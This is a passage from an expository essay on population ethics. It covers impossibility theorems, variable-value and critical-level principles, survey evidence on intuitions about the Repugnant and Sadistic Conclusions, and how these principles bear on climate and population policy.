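| 19 at 100 and 3,781 at 0.5 | 3,790.5 | 0.998 | −3,809.5 |
| 19 at 100 and one at −1 | 1,899 | 94.95 | 1,859 |
| Ten at 100 and ten at 2 | 1,020 | 51 | 980 |
| Ten at 100 and 3,790 at 1.5 | 6,685 | 1.76 | −915 |

The conditions imply that each population in the table is at least as good as the one below it. The 3,800 people at 1 are equally well off and have a slightly higher average than the unequal population in the next row. The unequal population is the same as the one with a person at −1, except that it has 3,781 good lives in place of that one bad life, so it must be at least as good if we are to avoid the Sadistic Conclusion. Minimal priority then allows us to replace nine excellent lives and the bad one with ten lives at 2.

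Adding ten people at 2 to the ten people at 100 is at least as good as adding 3,790 people at 1.5, which produces the population in the last row. The ten people at 100 alone are at least as good as 3,800 people at 2, who are at least as good as the population in the last row, since its average is only 1.76. Adding the 3,790 people is therefore not an improvement. If adding the ten people at 2 were worse than adding the 3,790, then adding the ten would be a loss. By the addition condition, adding the 3,790 would then be at least as bad, which contradicts the assumption that adding the ten is worse.

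But the first and last populations in the table are the same size, and everyone in the last is better off than anyone in the first. The last population is therefore better by dominance, which contradicts the rest of the table.

The scores show which ranking in the circle each principle rejects. The total principle ranks the last population above the one before it, because it treats enough people at 2 as better than ten people at 100. The average and critical-level principles rank adding the 3,781 good lives below adding the single bad one.

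Unlike Sakamoto's proof, this one assumes that we can rank every pair of populations. Arrhenius doubts that dropping the assumption would help. If welfare is all that matters and we can compare it between people, he sees no reason why we could not rank many excellent lives against many poor ones. Values such as liberty might make some populations incomparable, but we can set those values aside by considering only populations that are equally good in every respect other than welfare. He also proved a version without the assumption in his 1999 dissertation. His argument for comparability is weaker against the view that welfare itself consists of goods that are hard to compare, as Nebel's theory of higher goods implies.

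Arrhenius later proved six theorems with different conditions, and Thomas gives short proofs of them all in *Reconstructing Arrhenius's Impossibility Theorems*. The only condition all six theorems share is that if two populations are the same size, and everyone within each has the same welfare, the one with higher welfare is better. The simplest theorem's other condition is that enough extra people can make up for a small drop in everyone's welfare. Repeating this step leads from excellent lives to a larger population with lives barely worth living.

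Arrhenius's favored theorem, the sixth, weakens the condition about sadism. The weaker condition requires only that there be some number of truly abominable lives whose addition would be at least as bad as adding any number of good lives. The critical-level principle with a positive critical level violates even this. Thomas found a mistake in Arrhenius's proof and repaired it, but the repaired proof reaches a slightly weaker conclusion, which is still a form of the Very Repugnant Conclusion in which some unaffected people also exist.

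### When separability is one of the tests

Blackorby and colleagues state a theorem that replaces Arrhenius's conditions on additions and priority with the weaker form of separability, which lets a ranking depend on the number of unaffected people but not on their welfare. Together with their basic axioms, this form of separability allows the critical level to vary only with population size. They also require that critical levels never be negative. No principle can meet all these requirements and avoid both the Repugnant Conclusion and their whole-population version of the Sadistic Conclusion.

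In the simplest case, critical levels never fall as the population grows. Avoiding the Repugnant Conclusion then requires at least one level to be positive, which makes every later level positive too. From that point on, each extra person whose wellbeing is just above zero lowers the population's score, and enough of them will bring it below the score of any population in misery.

Their version of the Sadistic Conclusion is easier to avoid than Arrhenius's, so their theorem has to assume separability to produce a conflict. Giving up separability makes it possible to avoid both of the conclusions their theorem mentions, but it does not help against Arrhenius's theorem, which does not assume separability.

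Sakamoto links the two approaches with a broader definition of sadism. Suppose we require that if one group is better than another, adding it to any population is better than adding the other, and likewise for "at least as good". This requirement is equivalent to separability, so a critical level for one population must again be the critical level for all.

The earlier proof then works with this critical level in place of zero. If the critical level is 2, adding 790 people at 2 to the base population leaves it as good as before. The total is then 1,680, and sharing it equally gives 800 people at 2.1. So a separable principle that values equality and has a critical level implies that enough people just above that level can outweigh any other population.

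A rule can avoid this result if no addition is ever neutral. Sakamoto describes one that always ranks a smaller population above a larger one, and compares total welfare, or a transformed version of it, only when the sizes are equal. The rule is separable and passes the formal tests for continuity and equality, but it ranks one person at −1,000 above ten people at 10, so passing a list of axioms is not enough to make a rule acceptable.

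### Ng's compromise

The theorems apply to every possible formula, but they don't show how badly a particular one fails. Thomas Hurka suggested variable value principles in 1983, which shift from the total principle towards the average principle as the population grows. Ng's rule is one of these. It multiplies average welfare by 1 + k + k² + ..., with one term for each person and k between 0 and 1. With k = 0.9, the multiplier is 6.51 for ten people and 8.78 for twenty, and it never reaches 10.

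This limit blocks the Repugnant Conclusion, because the base population scores 65.1 and any number of people at welfare level 1 score less than 10. In the mere addition paradox, A scores 65.1, A+ scores 61.5 and B scores 70.3. Ng's rule therefore ranks B above A, as the total principle does, but it ranks A+ below A.

Ng accepts that adding good lives can count as a loss under this rule, and suggests choosing k close to 1 so that this happens only in less compelling cases. Arrhenius replies that the rule then resembles the total principle even for large populations. With k = 0.99, for example, the multiplier can rise to almost 100, and 312 people at 1 are enough to outrank the base population, compared with 101 under the total principle. Although a large enough population at 10 would still outrank any number of people at 1, the smaller trade is hardly less repugnant than before.

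Whatever k is, the rule leads to the Sadistic Conclusion, as it did in the earlier example with k = 0.9. It can even rank a population higher after people with negative welfare join it. With the same k, ten people at −10 score −65.1, and if ten more people join them at −1, the score rises to −48.3.

Other principles besides Ng's can also favor adding bad lives. The philosopher Alan Carter suggested that a good principle should favor both a higher total and a higher average. Blackorby and colleagues prove that any such principle sometimes counts adding a bad life as neutral and adding a slightly less bad one as an improvement. Suppose ten people are at −10. Adding someone at 0 is an improvement because it raises the average and leaves the total unchanged. Adding someone at −10 makes things worse because it lowers the total and leaves the average unchanged. The neutral level must therefore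 be between −10 and 0.

Hurka later proposed repairing Ng's rule in the same way as restricted average utilitarianism, by switching to total welfare whenever the average is zero or below. As in restricted average utilitarianism, adding miserable lives then no longer counts as an improvement, but the Sadistic Conclusion still follows.

Blackorby and colleagues also object that these compromises give moral importance to particular numbers of people. With k = 0.9, the multiplier has passed half its limit by the seventh person. A slower change would suit our world better, but to decide how slow, we would have to know how many people count as "many". Blackorby and colleagues find it hard to see how anyone could answer that without considering how many people the solar system or the universe could support. That number is a fact about what is possible, and it should not determine how good each outcome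 would be.

Bossert, Cato and Kamaga (2022), in *Revisiting variable-value population principles*, show that changing the multiplier will not fix the rule. They consider every principle that ranks populations of equally well-off people by multiplying a non-decreasing function of population size by the difference between the people's welfare and a reference level. Ng's rule, the critical-level principle and many others have this form. The proof also assumes that if we keep adding people at a given welfare level to a fixed group, the whole population eventually becomes about as good as one in which everyone is at that level. This limit property is a weaker version of an assumption in Spears and Budolfson's *Repugnant conclusions*. Given the limit property, every principle of this form that avoids the Repugnant Conclusion implies the Sadistic Conclusion and sometimes treats adding good lives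 as making a population worse.

The proof for a multiplier with an upper limit resembles the example of the 100 lives at 1. If one person in misery is added to a large population at a good level, the average hardly changes. If a vast number of people barely above zero are added instead, the average falls almost to zero, and the multiplier cannot rise enough to compensate.

They also give an example outside this family that avoids both conclusions and satisfies the limit property. It ranks every one-person population above every larger one and compares all other pairs by their totals. It would therefore rank one person in agony above a million people at 100, so it is another technical workaround rather than a serious proposal.

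Franz and Spears (2020), in *Mere Addition is equivalent to avoiding the Sadistic Conclusion*, prove that, under conditions they consider weak and uncontroversial, a rule avoids the Sadistic Conclusion if and only if it never counts the addition of good lives as a loss. Sakamoto's rule with the geometric mean must violate at least one of these conditions, because it avoids the Sadistic Conclusion even though adding a person at 1 to the base population lowers its score from 10.99 to about 9.1. With more ordinary rules, however, anyone who rejects mere addition to escape Parfit's paradox should expect the Sadistic Conclusion to follow.

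### Sider's rule and equality

In 1991 Sider proposed reducing the weight of individual lives instead of the weight of the average. His rule ranks people with positive welfare from best off to worst off. The first person's welfare counts in full, the second person's is multiplied by a fraction k, the third's by k² and so on. The rule handles people with negative welfare separately, starting with the worst off, and then adds the two totals.

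Adding a good life never lowers this score, so the rule avoids the Sadistic Conclusion. It also avoids the Repugnant Conclusion, because with k = 0.9 any number of people at 1 again score less than 10. Bossert and colleagues' theorem does not apply to the rule, because the rule violates the limit property. One person at 100 keeps full weight no matter how many people at 1 are added, so the combined population always scores at least 100, while any number of people at 1.1 score less than 11.

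The same feature makes the rule biased against equality. In the mere addition paradox, A scores 65.1, A+ 74.2 and B 70.3, so the rule ranks B below A+ even though B has a higher total, a higher average and no inequality. The ten people at 10 in A+ get most of the weight, so their loss of 2 each in B outweighs the others' gain of 4 each.

If two people are both at 10, the score is 10 + 9 = 19. If one is at 12 and the other at 7.8, the score is 12 + 7.02 = 19.02, so the rule ranks the unequal pair higher even though their total is lower. Arrhenius shows that, for any equal population of at least two people with good lives, the rule ranks some unequal population of the same size with a lower average as better. The bias toward inequality grows with population size. In a population of 100 people at 10, a gain of 0.001 for one person outweighs another person's fall from 10 to 0.

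Arrhenius adds an example from Krister Bykvist. The world already contains many people in misery, and we could add two more, one whose life is just worth living and one who would suffer like everyone else. The rule counts the good life in full and the extra life of suffering for almost nothing, so adding the pair counts as an improvement. With 100 people already at −100, adding one person at 1 and another at −100 raises the score by about 0.997.

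Pivato, in *Rank-additive Population Axiology*, notes that Sider knew the rule was anti-egalitarian and proposed it only as a counterexample to a conjectured impossibility result. It works as a counterexample because it avoids both conclusions and never counts good lives as a loss. But the conflict returns if we also require even a weak preference for equality.

A natural fix is to give the most weight to the worst-off person and the least to the best-off. Geir Asheim and Stéphane Zuber developed a family of such rules, which Bossert and colleagues describe. With k = 0.9, a reference level of zero and full weight on the worst-off person, A scores about 65.1, A+ 48.8 and B 70.3. B now ranks above A+, but the good lives added in A+ lower the score. The Sadistic Conclusion also returns. Adding one person at −1 to the base population gives a score of about 57.6, while adding 100 people at 1 gives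 about 10, because those 100 people become the worst-off and get most of the weight.

### Restricted critical-level utilitarianism

Blackorby and colleagues' three-band principle, which they call restricted critical-level utilitarianism, is the most carefully designed of the compromises. With a critical level of 2, its formula is:

- **Average above 2:** n(a − 2)
- **Average above 0 but no higher than 2:** a/2 − 1
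- **Average of 0 or below:** na − 1

Subtracting 1 keeps the bands from overlapping. Scores in the top band are positive, scores in the middle band are above −1 but no higher than 0, and scores in the bottom band are −1 or lower. The formula avoids the Repugnant Conclusion because a population of lives barely worth living cannot reach the top band, however large it is. It avoids the whole-population version of the Sadistic Conclusion because only populations with an average of zero or below fall into the bottom band.

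The principle gives up separability, as the example of the family with Euclid shows, but the published calculation contains an error. If Euclid's welfare is 10, option y contains four people with a total of 22, so its average is 5.5 and its score is 14, against 15 for x. The paper prints an average of 6.5 and a score of 18 for y, which would put y ahead, although the text correctly says that x is better. The error does not affect the conclusion that the principle is not separable, because Euclid's welfare can still reverse the ranking.

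Another problem is that the formula ranks populations in the middle band only by their averages, so one person at 1.9 ranks above a million people at 1.8. Blackorby and colleagues reject the average principle because of such stark trade-offs. The formula still implies Arrhenius's version of the Sadistic Conclusion.

Blackorby and colleagues prefer the unrestricted critical-level principle to the restricted one because they care more about separability. They add that the choice may not matter in practice, since both principles rank the available options the same way if average welfare across all of history is above the critical level in every option.

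### The rules and the tests

The table uses a critical level of 2, and k = 0.9 for Ng's and Sider's rules. "Geometric mean" is the T/(1 + T) version of Sakamoto's rule. The number of passes is a poor guide to which rule is best, because some failures are much worse than others. For example, Sider's rule fails only two tests, but Sider did not recommend it.

| Test | Total | Average | Critical-level | Ng | Sider | Restricted critical-level | Geometric mean |
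|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids the Repugnant Conclusion | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Avoids the Sadistic Conclusion about additions | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Avoids the Sadistic Conclusion about whole populations | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Adding good lives never makes things worse | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Fail | Fail |
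| Adding bad lives always makes things worse | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| At the same size, an equal population with a higher average is better | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Large enough gains can make up for one neutral life | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Unaffected people make no difference | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |

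## What surveys and expert agreement show about the counterintuitive verdicts

The case against each principle rests on verdicts that seem wrong, but philosophers usually report only their own reactions and those of colleagues. A few researchers have tested such cases on the public. *Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022) reports nine online experiments with people in the United States. The abstract gives 5,776 participants, but the recruits listed for each study add up to 4,776. The analyses cover the 4,191 who passed the checks and accepted the scenarios' assumptions. Most of the experiments used a happiness scale from −100, the worst suffering imaginable, to 100, the greatest bliss, with 0 as neutral.

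### Adding one person

In one experiment, 157 participants imagined a world of a million people at happiness level 0 and rated how adding one person would change it. A rating of 4 meant the new world was equally good, and 7 meant it was much better. The mean rating was 5.06 for a newcomer at 100, 4.23 for one at 0 and 3.08 for one at −100. On average, participants thought adding a happy person made the world better by about as much as adding an unhappy person made it worse. They did not share the intuition that adding happy people is neutral.

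On all three principles, adding the newcomer at 100 is an improvement, so that rating can't help us choose between them. The rating of the newcomer at 0 is more informative, because this addition changes nothing on the total and average principles but is a loss if the critical level is positive. Participants leaned slightly towards seeing it as an improvement.

A second experiment, with 369 participants, varied the size of the existing world. The mean rating for adding a happy person was 5.64 when the world was empty and 4.74 when it already contained ten billion people at welfare level 0. For an unhappy person, the ratings were 2.38 and 3.14. The total principle treats each addition as equally important in both worlds, so these answers fit the average principle or a variable value principle better. But the ratings may also differ because one more person seems less noticeable among ten billion.

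### Numbers against quality of life

Another 789 participants chose between two civilizations that were identical except that one was ten times as large. Participants read that neither would be overpopulated or run out of resources. Ratings above 4 indicate a preference for the larger civilization.

| Everyone's life | 1,000 or 10,000 people | 1 million or 10 million | 1 billion or 10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
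| Happy | 5.12 | 4.33 | 3.71 |
| Neutral | 4.65 | 3.98 | 3.48 |
| Unhappy | 3.04 | 2.56 | 2.32 |

Someone who followed the average principle would answer 4 every time. Participants instead preferred fewer unhappy people at every size, as the total principle implies, but preferred more happy people only up to a point. Their ratings for neutral lives fell almost as much as those for happy lives (1.17 versus 1.41), so most of the fall seems to reflect a dislike of huge populations, regardless of how good the lives are. Several participants mentioned crowding, even though the instructions had ruled it out.

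The economist Dean Spears had found a similar mixture earlier, in *Making people happy or making happy people?* (2017). Increasing an option's population made participants more likely to choose it. Caviola and colleagues report that in one of his studies, 46% of participants ranked a larger population of excellent lives above a smaller one, while 69% ranked a smaller population of bad lives above a larger one.

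Caviola's team also tested whether people care about the average when totals are equal. They asked 825 participants to compare 4,000 people at welfare 60 with 6,000 at 40, or 4,000 at −60 with 6,000 at −40. Participants clearly preferred the 4,000 people in the first comparison, and they preferred the 6,000 in the second. The first preference fits both the average principle and a critical level of 2, which gives the smaller population 232,000 and the larger 228,000. The second fits only the average principle, because a critical level of 2 gives the larger population a lower score, −252,000 against −248,000.

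Only 47% of these participants recognized that the totals were equal, and far fewer could calculate them. But those who answered all the arithmetic questions correctly had the same preferences, so confusion about totals doesn't explain the result.

In a further experiment, 461 participants compared 1,000 people at happiness level 100 with a larger, less happy population, a pair that the two principles rank differently. The researchers told some participants to follow their gut reaction and others to think long and hard. Ratings above 4 again favor the larger population.

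| Larger population | Gut reaction | Reflection |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 at 90 | 4.79 | 5.04 |
| 100,000 at 70 | 3.51 | 4.21 |
| 100,000 at 50 | 2.71 | 3.28 |
| 1 million at 50 | 2.87 | 3.49 |
| 1 billion at 50 | 2.91 | 3.55 |

The total principle favors the larger population in every row, and the average principle favors the smaller one. A critical level of about 70 would roughly match the whole pattern. But at that level, adding someone at 60 would be a loss and adding someone at 0 would be a large loss, which participants in the first experiment did not think.

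The researchers infer that people would also prefer 1,000 people at 100 to any number at 1, as Parfit assumed. This is a reasonable guess, since most participants did not prefer even a billion people at 50, but they were not asked about the Repugnant Conclusion itself.

### Adding unhappy people to raise the average

In an experiment with 482 participants, some compared 1,000 people at welfare level −100 with a population containing the same 1,000 people and another 1,000 at −10, −50 or −90. Surprisingly, they ranked the larger population higher on average, even when the extra people were at −90. Telling participants to reflect weakened this preference only slightly, and the difference was not statistically significant.

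Only the average principle gives this verdict, which Parfit called absurd in Hell Three.

However, when the researchers asked in general terms whether it is good or bad for new unhappy people to exist if they are less unhappy than the current average, the mean answer was that it is bad. About 35% of participants gave answers that fit the average principle in the specific cases and then an answer that fits the total principle on this general question. The wording of the cases may explain the conflict. Participants compared two separate civilizations without being told that one was the other with more people in it, so they may have judged each by what life there was typically like.

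Caviola and colleagues describe these answers as similar to the Sadistic Conclusion. But no case compared adding unhappy people with adding happy ones, so we can't infer that participants would accept that conclusion.

In the happy version of the experiment, participants who answered quickly tended to think that adding 1,000 people at happiness level 50 to a population of 1,000 at level 100 made things worse. Those who reflected were nearly indifferent. This is some evidence that the Mere Addition Principle, too, is less obvious to the public than to many of the philosophers who defend it.

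### How much suffering counts

Three of the experiments asked what share of a population must be happy for the world to be better than no world at all. When happiness felt like falling in love and unhappiness felt like torture, the mean answer was about 76%. When participants had accepted that the good and bad experiences were equally intense, it fell to 62%. The most common answer in that version was 51%, as the total principle implies, which means many participants gave suffering no extra weight.

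A positive critical level would also require more than half the population to be happy, because a world is better than an empty one only if its average welfare is above that level. But that share would be closer to half when the experiences are more intense. Participants instead required 65% when both happiness and suffering were mild and 72% when both were extreme, a pattern that extra weight for suffering explains better.

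The exact percentages are not very trustworthy. If "mildly happy" means a level of 1, as the scale suggested, the total principle requires 991 of 1,000 people to be mildly happy to outweigh the suffering of the rest at −100. If the happy people are at 100 and the rest are at −1, ten happy people are enough. Participants' mean answers were 82% and 62%, respectively, so they responded to intensity far less than the total principle requires.

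The wording of the question also affects people's answers. In one of the two expert evaluations summarized in Reinstein's *Unjournal eval of Caviola et al 2022*, Stijn Bruers suspects that asking when a world is "overall positive" raises the share of happy people that respondents require. He suggests also asking when it is overall negative. If respondents then required a large majority to be unhappy, they would be treating happiness and suffering alike. Asking about an action changes the answer much more. According to *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes*, an article by the Center for Reducing Suffering, an advocacy group, people wanted roughly 100 happy people for each unhappy one before they would push a button to create a new world. Some of them may have thought that a world with a lower ratio would be good without thinking they had the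 right to create it.

### Whether a good life is a reason to have a child

Spears (2019), in *The Asymmetry of Population Ethics*, tested the claim, which Frick defends, that a miserable life is a reason not to have a child but a happy life is no reason to have one. Participants read about a couple with two children who were undecided about a third, then classified possible facts, such as that the child would have an especially happy life, as reasons for having the child, reasons against, or irrelevant. In two studies with 232 and 186 participants, about 74% counted both the happy life and the miserable life as relevant. Only 12.5% in the first study and 15.1% in the second counted the miserable life as relevant but not the happy one.

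Participants who read about the happy life first were more likely to give that answer. This effect occurred mainly among people who scored poorly on a short test of tricky arithmetic that psychologists use to measure how readily people question their first response.

Aaron (2022), in *Reply to Spears's 'The Asymmetry of Population Ethics'*, points out that support was much lower in a follow-up study, where participants learned the child's quality of life on a scale from 0 to 10. Even at level 10, only about 47% counted that quality of life as a reason to have the child. This is a large drop for a change of wording, but Spears divided 239 participants among eleven levels, so only about twenty people saw each one.

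Aaron also doubts that the 74% meant what Spears took them to mean. Participants may have thought that a happy child would bring joy to the family. They may also have thought that the child's happiness would remove the couple's worries, or make up for bad things in the child's life, but was not in itself a reason to have the child. The survey had no separate answer for these views, so anyone who held them would probably have chosen "reason for".

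Spears (2022) answers in *Reply to Aaron* that an intuition is supposed to come before theory, and that if isolating it takes so much philosophical care, it is just another scholarly claim. He thinks support this partial and malleable can't outweigh well-supported principles of welfare economics, whether a quarter, a half or three-quarters of people share the intuition. This is a good reply to anyone who defends the asymmetry only because it is intuitive. But Aaron's criticism still weakens the survey as evidence that people think happy lives are worth adding for their own sake.

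### The 2021 joint statement

Specialists are more divided about the Repugnant Conclusion than its name suggests. Zuber, Venkatesh and colleagues (2021), in *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?*, published a joint statement by 29 researchers, including Broome, Greaves, Ng and Tännsjö. They agreed on three claims:

- A theory can be adequate even if it implies the Repugnant Conclusion.
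- The fact that many plausible principles imply it is no reason to doubt that ethics is coherent.
- Other properties of a theory matter too, and may prove decisive.

The signatories did not endorse the conclusion or the total principle, and they left open whether avoiding the conclusion is desirable. They also disagreed about why the three claims are true. Some distrust the intuition, for reasons like Huemer's and Tännsjö's, or read the impossibility theorems as arguments for the conclusion. Others think the idea of a life worth living makes no sense until we know which additions improve a population, so we can't use it to test a ranking. Another argument is that if the people in Z could not have had better lives, and different people would live in A, then Z may not be worse for anyone.

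The statement also gives a practical reason. The population of Z may be too large ever to exist, so a theory that ranks it above A might never recommend anything repugnant. Someone who is sure that A is better can still judge theories mainly by the choices we might actually face. But an imaginary case can show that a theory gives the wrong account of what makes outcomes good, even if it gives the right advice in practice.

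In online discussion of the statement, critics objected that a list of signatories is not an argument. They said that the signatories had not surveyed their field, and that thirty equally prominent people might have signed the opposite statement. Defenders replied that the statement collects arguments that others had already published, and that joint statements are common in the sciences.

The critics are right that the signatures don't make the three claims more plausible to someone who has already considered the arguments. But the signatures do show that some competent judges don't regard the Repugnant Conclusion as disqualifying. Anyone who rejects the total principle because they think this implication is obviously unacceptable now has to explain why these specialists are mistaken. Zuber and colleagues note that Parfit came to think it was a mistake to reject strong arguments merely because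 their conclusions are implausible.

### Whether such evidence can favor one principle

The next table compares participants' average judgments with the three principles, using a critical level of 2 on the happiness scale.

| Change | Participants | Total | Average | Critical-level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add one person at 0 to a million at 0 | Slightly better | Equal | Equal | Worse |
| 10 million happy people instead of 1 million | Better | Better | Equal | Better |
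| 10 billion happy people instead of 1 billion | Worse | Better | Equal | Better |
| 10 billion unhappy people instead of 1 billion | Worse | Worse | Equal | Worse |
| 4,000 people at 60 instead of 6,000 at 40 | Better | Equal | Better | Better |
| 1 billion people at 50 instead of 1,000 at 100 | Worse | Better | Worse | Better |
| Add 1,000 people at −90 to 1,000 at −100 | Better | Worse | Better | Worse |

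No principle matches every answer, and counting matches would be a poor way to choose between them. The average principle matches the answer in the last row, but participants rejected that judgment when they considered it in general terms. The second evaluator in Reinstein's summary adds that an average of conflicting moral views may not be anyone's view. In the experiment with added unhappy or less happy people, at most 40% of participants chose the answer at the average principle's end of the scale, and at most 16% chose the one at the total principle's end.

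One could give more weight to answers that survive reflection. Spears draws on the psychologist Joshua Greene, who argues that we should trust deliberate reasoning over gut reactions to unfamiliar problems, because neither evolution nor experience has prepared us for them. Choosing between populations is such a problem, and reflection moved answers toward the total principle.

Reflection changed participants' preferences only a little, and those who reflected still preferred 1,000 people at happiness level 100 to a billion at level 50. The effect may also come more from arithmetic than from moral insight. The questions stated each group's happiness level, so participants could often read off the average but had to multiply to find the total. Caviola and colleagues expect that intuition might favor the total if it were easier to see. Specialists, who have reflected longest on these cases,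 still disagree.

Surveys are more useful for checking claims about what everyone finds obvious. For example, they provide evidence against the claim that most people are neutral about adding happy lives. But the experiments leave out the most important comparison for the critical-level principle, between adding one person at −1 and adding 100 people at 1, so we don't know how many people would reject the principle's answer.

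## Applying the principles to climate and population policy

Suppose a population policy would increase the next generation from 8 billion people, each with a welfare of 7, to 10 billion, each with fewer resources and therefore a welfare of 6. Nobody else's welfare would change.

### From a forecast to a ranking

| Principle | 8 billion at 7 | 10 billion at 6 | Better generation |
|---|---|---|---|
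| Total | 56 billion | 60 billion | Larger |
| Average | 7 | 6 | Smaller |
| Critical level of 1 | 48 billion | 50 billion | Larger |
| Critical level of 2 | 40 billion | 40 billion | Equally good |
| Critical level of 3 | 32 billion | 30 billion | Smaller |

The critical-level ranking changes at 2 because the larger generation has 2 more units of welfare for each extra person.

The average principle also requires us to count people who have died. If 100 billion people lived in the past with an average welfare of 2, the average across history is 2.370 with the smaller generation and 2.364 with the larger, so the smaller is still better. If their average welfare was 1, the figures are 1.444 and 1.455, so the larger is better. The ranking changes when average past welfare is 1.6. With z billion unaffected people, it changes at 2 − 40/z, which approaches 2 as z grows, as we would expect because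 the average and critical-level principles converge. Past people do not affect the other two principles' rankings.

These scores depend on the forecast that the larger generation will have a welfare of 6. If we leave past people out, the larger generation is better on the total principle when its welfare is above 5.6, on the critical-level principle (with a level of 2) when it is above 6, and on the average principle when it is above 7. At 5.5 all three favor the smaller generation, and at 7.5 all three favor the larger. Two people may therefore both want fewer births but disagree about ethics, if one accepts the average principle and the other accepts the total principle but expects crowding to do more damage.

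The total principle also doesn't imply that endless growth is best when resources are limited. If average welfare falls by half a unit for every extra billion people, as it does between our two generations, total welfare is highest at 11 billion people, with average welfare of 5.5. With a critical level of 2, the best size is 9 billion, with average welfare of 6.5. The average principle ranks smaller generations higher for as long as this pattern holds.

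### Climate policy under two objectives

Broome warns that we can't work out what to do about climate change until we know how to value changes in population, because the loss of population may be a large part of what would make a catastrophe bad. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body, wrote that the choice between promoting total and average well-being "will make a great difference to the conclusions we reach".

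Scovronick, Budolfson and colleagues (2017), in *Impact of population growth and population ethics on climate change mitigation policy*, measured the difference with DICE, a widely used model built by the economist William Nordhaus. DICE weighs the cost of cutting emissions now against the later damage from warming, and calculates the carbon price that gives the best result over time. Its standard objective is a discounted total. For each period, it multiplies average well-being by the number of people, gives later periods less weight, and adds up the results. They compared this with an average objective, which doesn't multiply by population. This objective averages within each period instead of across everyone who ever lives, so it is closer to Grill's sum of averages than to the average principle.

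The UN's high and low population projections assume half a child more and half a child fewer per woman than its medium projection. Under the total objective, the model's best carbon price was 85% higher with the high projection than with the low one in 2025, and 120% higher in 2050. Under the average objective, the difference in 2025 was only 5%.

A larger future population affects the carbon price because it produces more emissions and because warming will hurt more people. Under the average objective, only the emissions count, and they take decades to build up. The total objective also gives more weight to periods with more people. In the model, this extra weight affects the carbon price about as much as changing the yearly discount on future well-being from 0.1% to 1.5%, a choice climate economists have argued about for years.

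These results concern the best carbon price for a given population. The researchers also asked which population would be better if the world adopted the best climate policy for each.

| Objective | High projection | Medium projection | Low projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 99.5 | 100 | 100.6 |
| Total | 192.3 | 100 | 40.4 |

The smaller population is slightly better under the average objective but much worse under the total objective. This is a problem for people who recommend slower population growth as a climate policy, because according to Scovronick and colleagues, every climate model of this type that has a social objective uses the total. Under that objective, the loss from having fewer people far exceeds the climate benefit. Slower growth could still be better overall if it had large enough benefits that the model leaves out.

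The exact percentages in the second row mean little because they depend on the income level set as zero. The default in DICE is a yearly income of $3,775 per person. If zero is set at $730 instead, the high projection scores 144 and the low one 71. The ranking is much more stable. The larger population is better even with a critical level of $10,000, which the researchers consider too high because it is about the average income in Morocco or Ukraine. Extra people count as losses for several decades, but the model assumes that their descendants will be richer, and these later gains outweigh the losses. The high and low projections are equally good only at a critical level of $43,915, roughly the average income in the UK at the time.

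The critical level doesn't affect the best carbon price for a given population, because it never changes the ranking of outcomes with the same number of people. People who disagree about the critical level can therefore agree on a carbon tax, as long as the tax doesn't change how many people will live.

### Whether climate policy can do without an answer

Arrhenius, Budolfson and Spears (2021), in *Does Climate Change Policy Depend Importantly on Population Ethics?*, give two reasons to think that Broome's worry is exaggerated. One is that different principles may recommend the same policy. For example, if the total and average principles both imply that more decarbonization is always better, then both recommend decarbonizing completely, even if they disagree about the size of the benefit.

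Their more realistic example is investment in the education and status of young women in developing countries. They assume that the women and the people around them would be better off, and that some of the women would choose to have fewer children. The lower threat from climate change would also make more good lives possible in the long run than the lower birth rate prevents. Average welfare and the expected number of people would both rise, so every plausible principle favors the investment.

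Most of the disagreement depends on what is assumed about the long run. If fewer births now do not lead to more lives later, the total principle counts the missing lives as a loss, as it does in DICE. Whether climate change threatens the number of future people enough to reverse that conclusion is a factual question that the example doesn't answer. Arrhenius and colleagues present the example as a case where the principles can agree, and they name situations where agreement may fail. A politician with limited influence may need to know how much worse 95% decarbonization is than 100%, and the principles can differ on that even when they agree about the best option. Policies that affect wild animals are another exception, because they may change the number of animals much more than their average welfare.

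The other reason concerns the impossibility theorems, which assume that populations can be arbitrarily large. No real policy could produce more people than there are atoms in the universe, about 10⁸⁰. Arrhenius and colleagues therefore suggest a family of principles that rank populations below a limit like this exactly as the total principle does, and leave open how to rank larger ones. Such a principle doesn't imply the Repugnant Conclusion, because that conclusion requires populations of unlimited size.

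This is a good reason to keep analyzing policy while the theorems remain unsolved, but it doesn't remove much of what people find repugnant. Another suggested limit is 10⁵⁸ people. Slightly more than a trillion people with a welfare of 1 would still outrank ten billion with a welfare of 100, and a trillion is far below that limit. The limit prevents a larger population from outranking the ten billion only if its members have a welfare below 10⁻⁴⁶. It also doesn't help with the choice between 8 and 10 billion people, since both are well within it.

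### Economic growth when population counts

Economists usually measure growth by income or consumption per person, which gives a country no credit for having more people. Adhami, Bils and colleagues (2025), in *Population and Welfare*, calculated growth in total welfare instead. For each year, they multiply the number of people alive by the welfare each gets from that year's consumption. They then express the growth of this total as the growth in consumption per person that would be equally good:

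welfare growth = growth in consumption per person + v × population growth

Here v is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. For the United States in 2006, they start from the Environmental Protection Agency's value of $7.4 million for preventing one death. A middle-aged American had about 40 years left to live, so each year is worth $185,000. Consumption was $38,000 per person, so v is about 4.87. A 1% increase in population therefore counts as much as a 4.87% increase in everyone's consumption. They assume that v is lower where people consume less.

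Across 101 countries between 1960 and 2019, consumption per person grew by an average of 2.1% a year and total welfare by 6.2%, fast enough to double living standards every 33 years and total welfare every 12. Ranking countries by growth in total welfare instead of consumption per person raises Mexico from the 36th percentile to the 88th and lowers Germany to the 11th. In the 2010s, Japan's consumption per person grew by 0.4% a year, but its total welfare shrank by 0.3% a year because its population was falling.

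The results depend heavily on the zero point. Adhami and colleagues set zero at the value of being dead, which their formula reaches at a consumption of about $290 a year. If we instead set the critical level at $3,800 in the same formula, v falls by about 2.57 everywhere, so each country's welfare growth falls by 2.57 times its population growth. That level is a tenth of American consumption in 2006 and close to the zero in DICE.

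| Yearly growth, 1960–2019 | Consumption per person | Total welfare, zero at $290 | Critical level of $3,800 |
|---|---|---|---|
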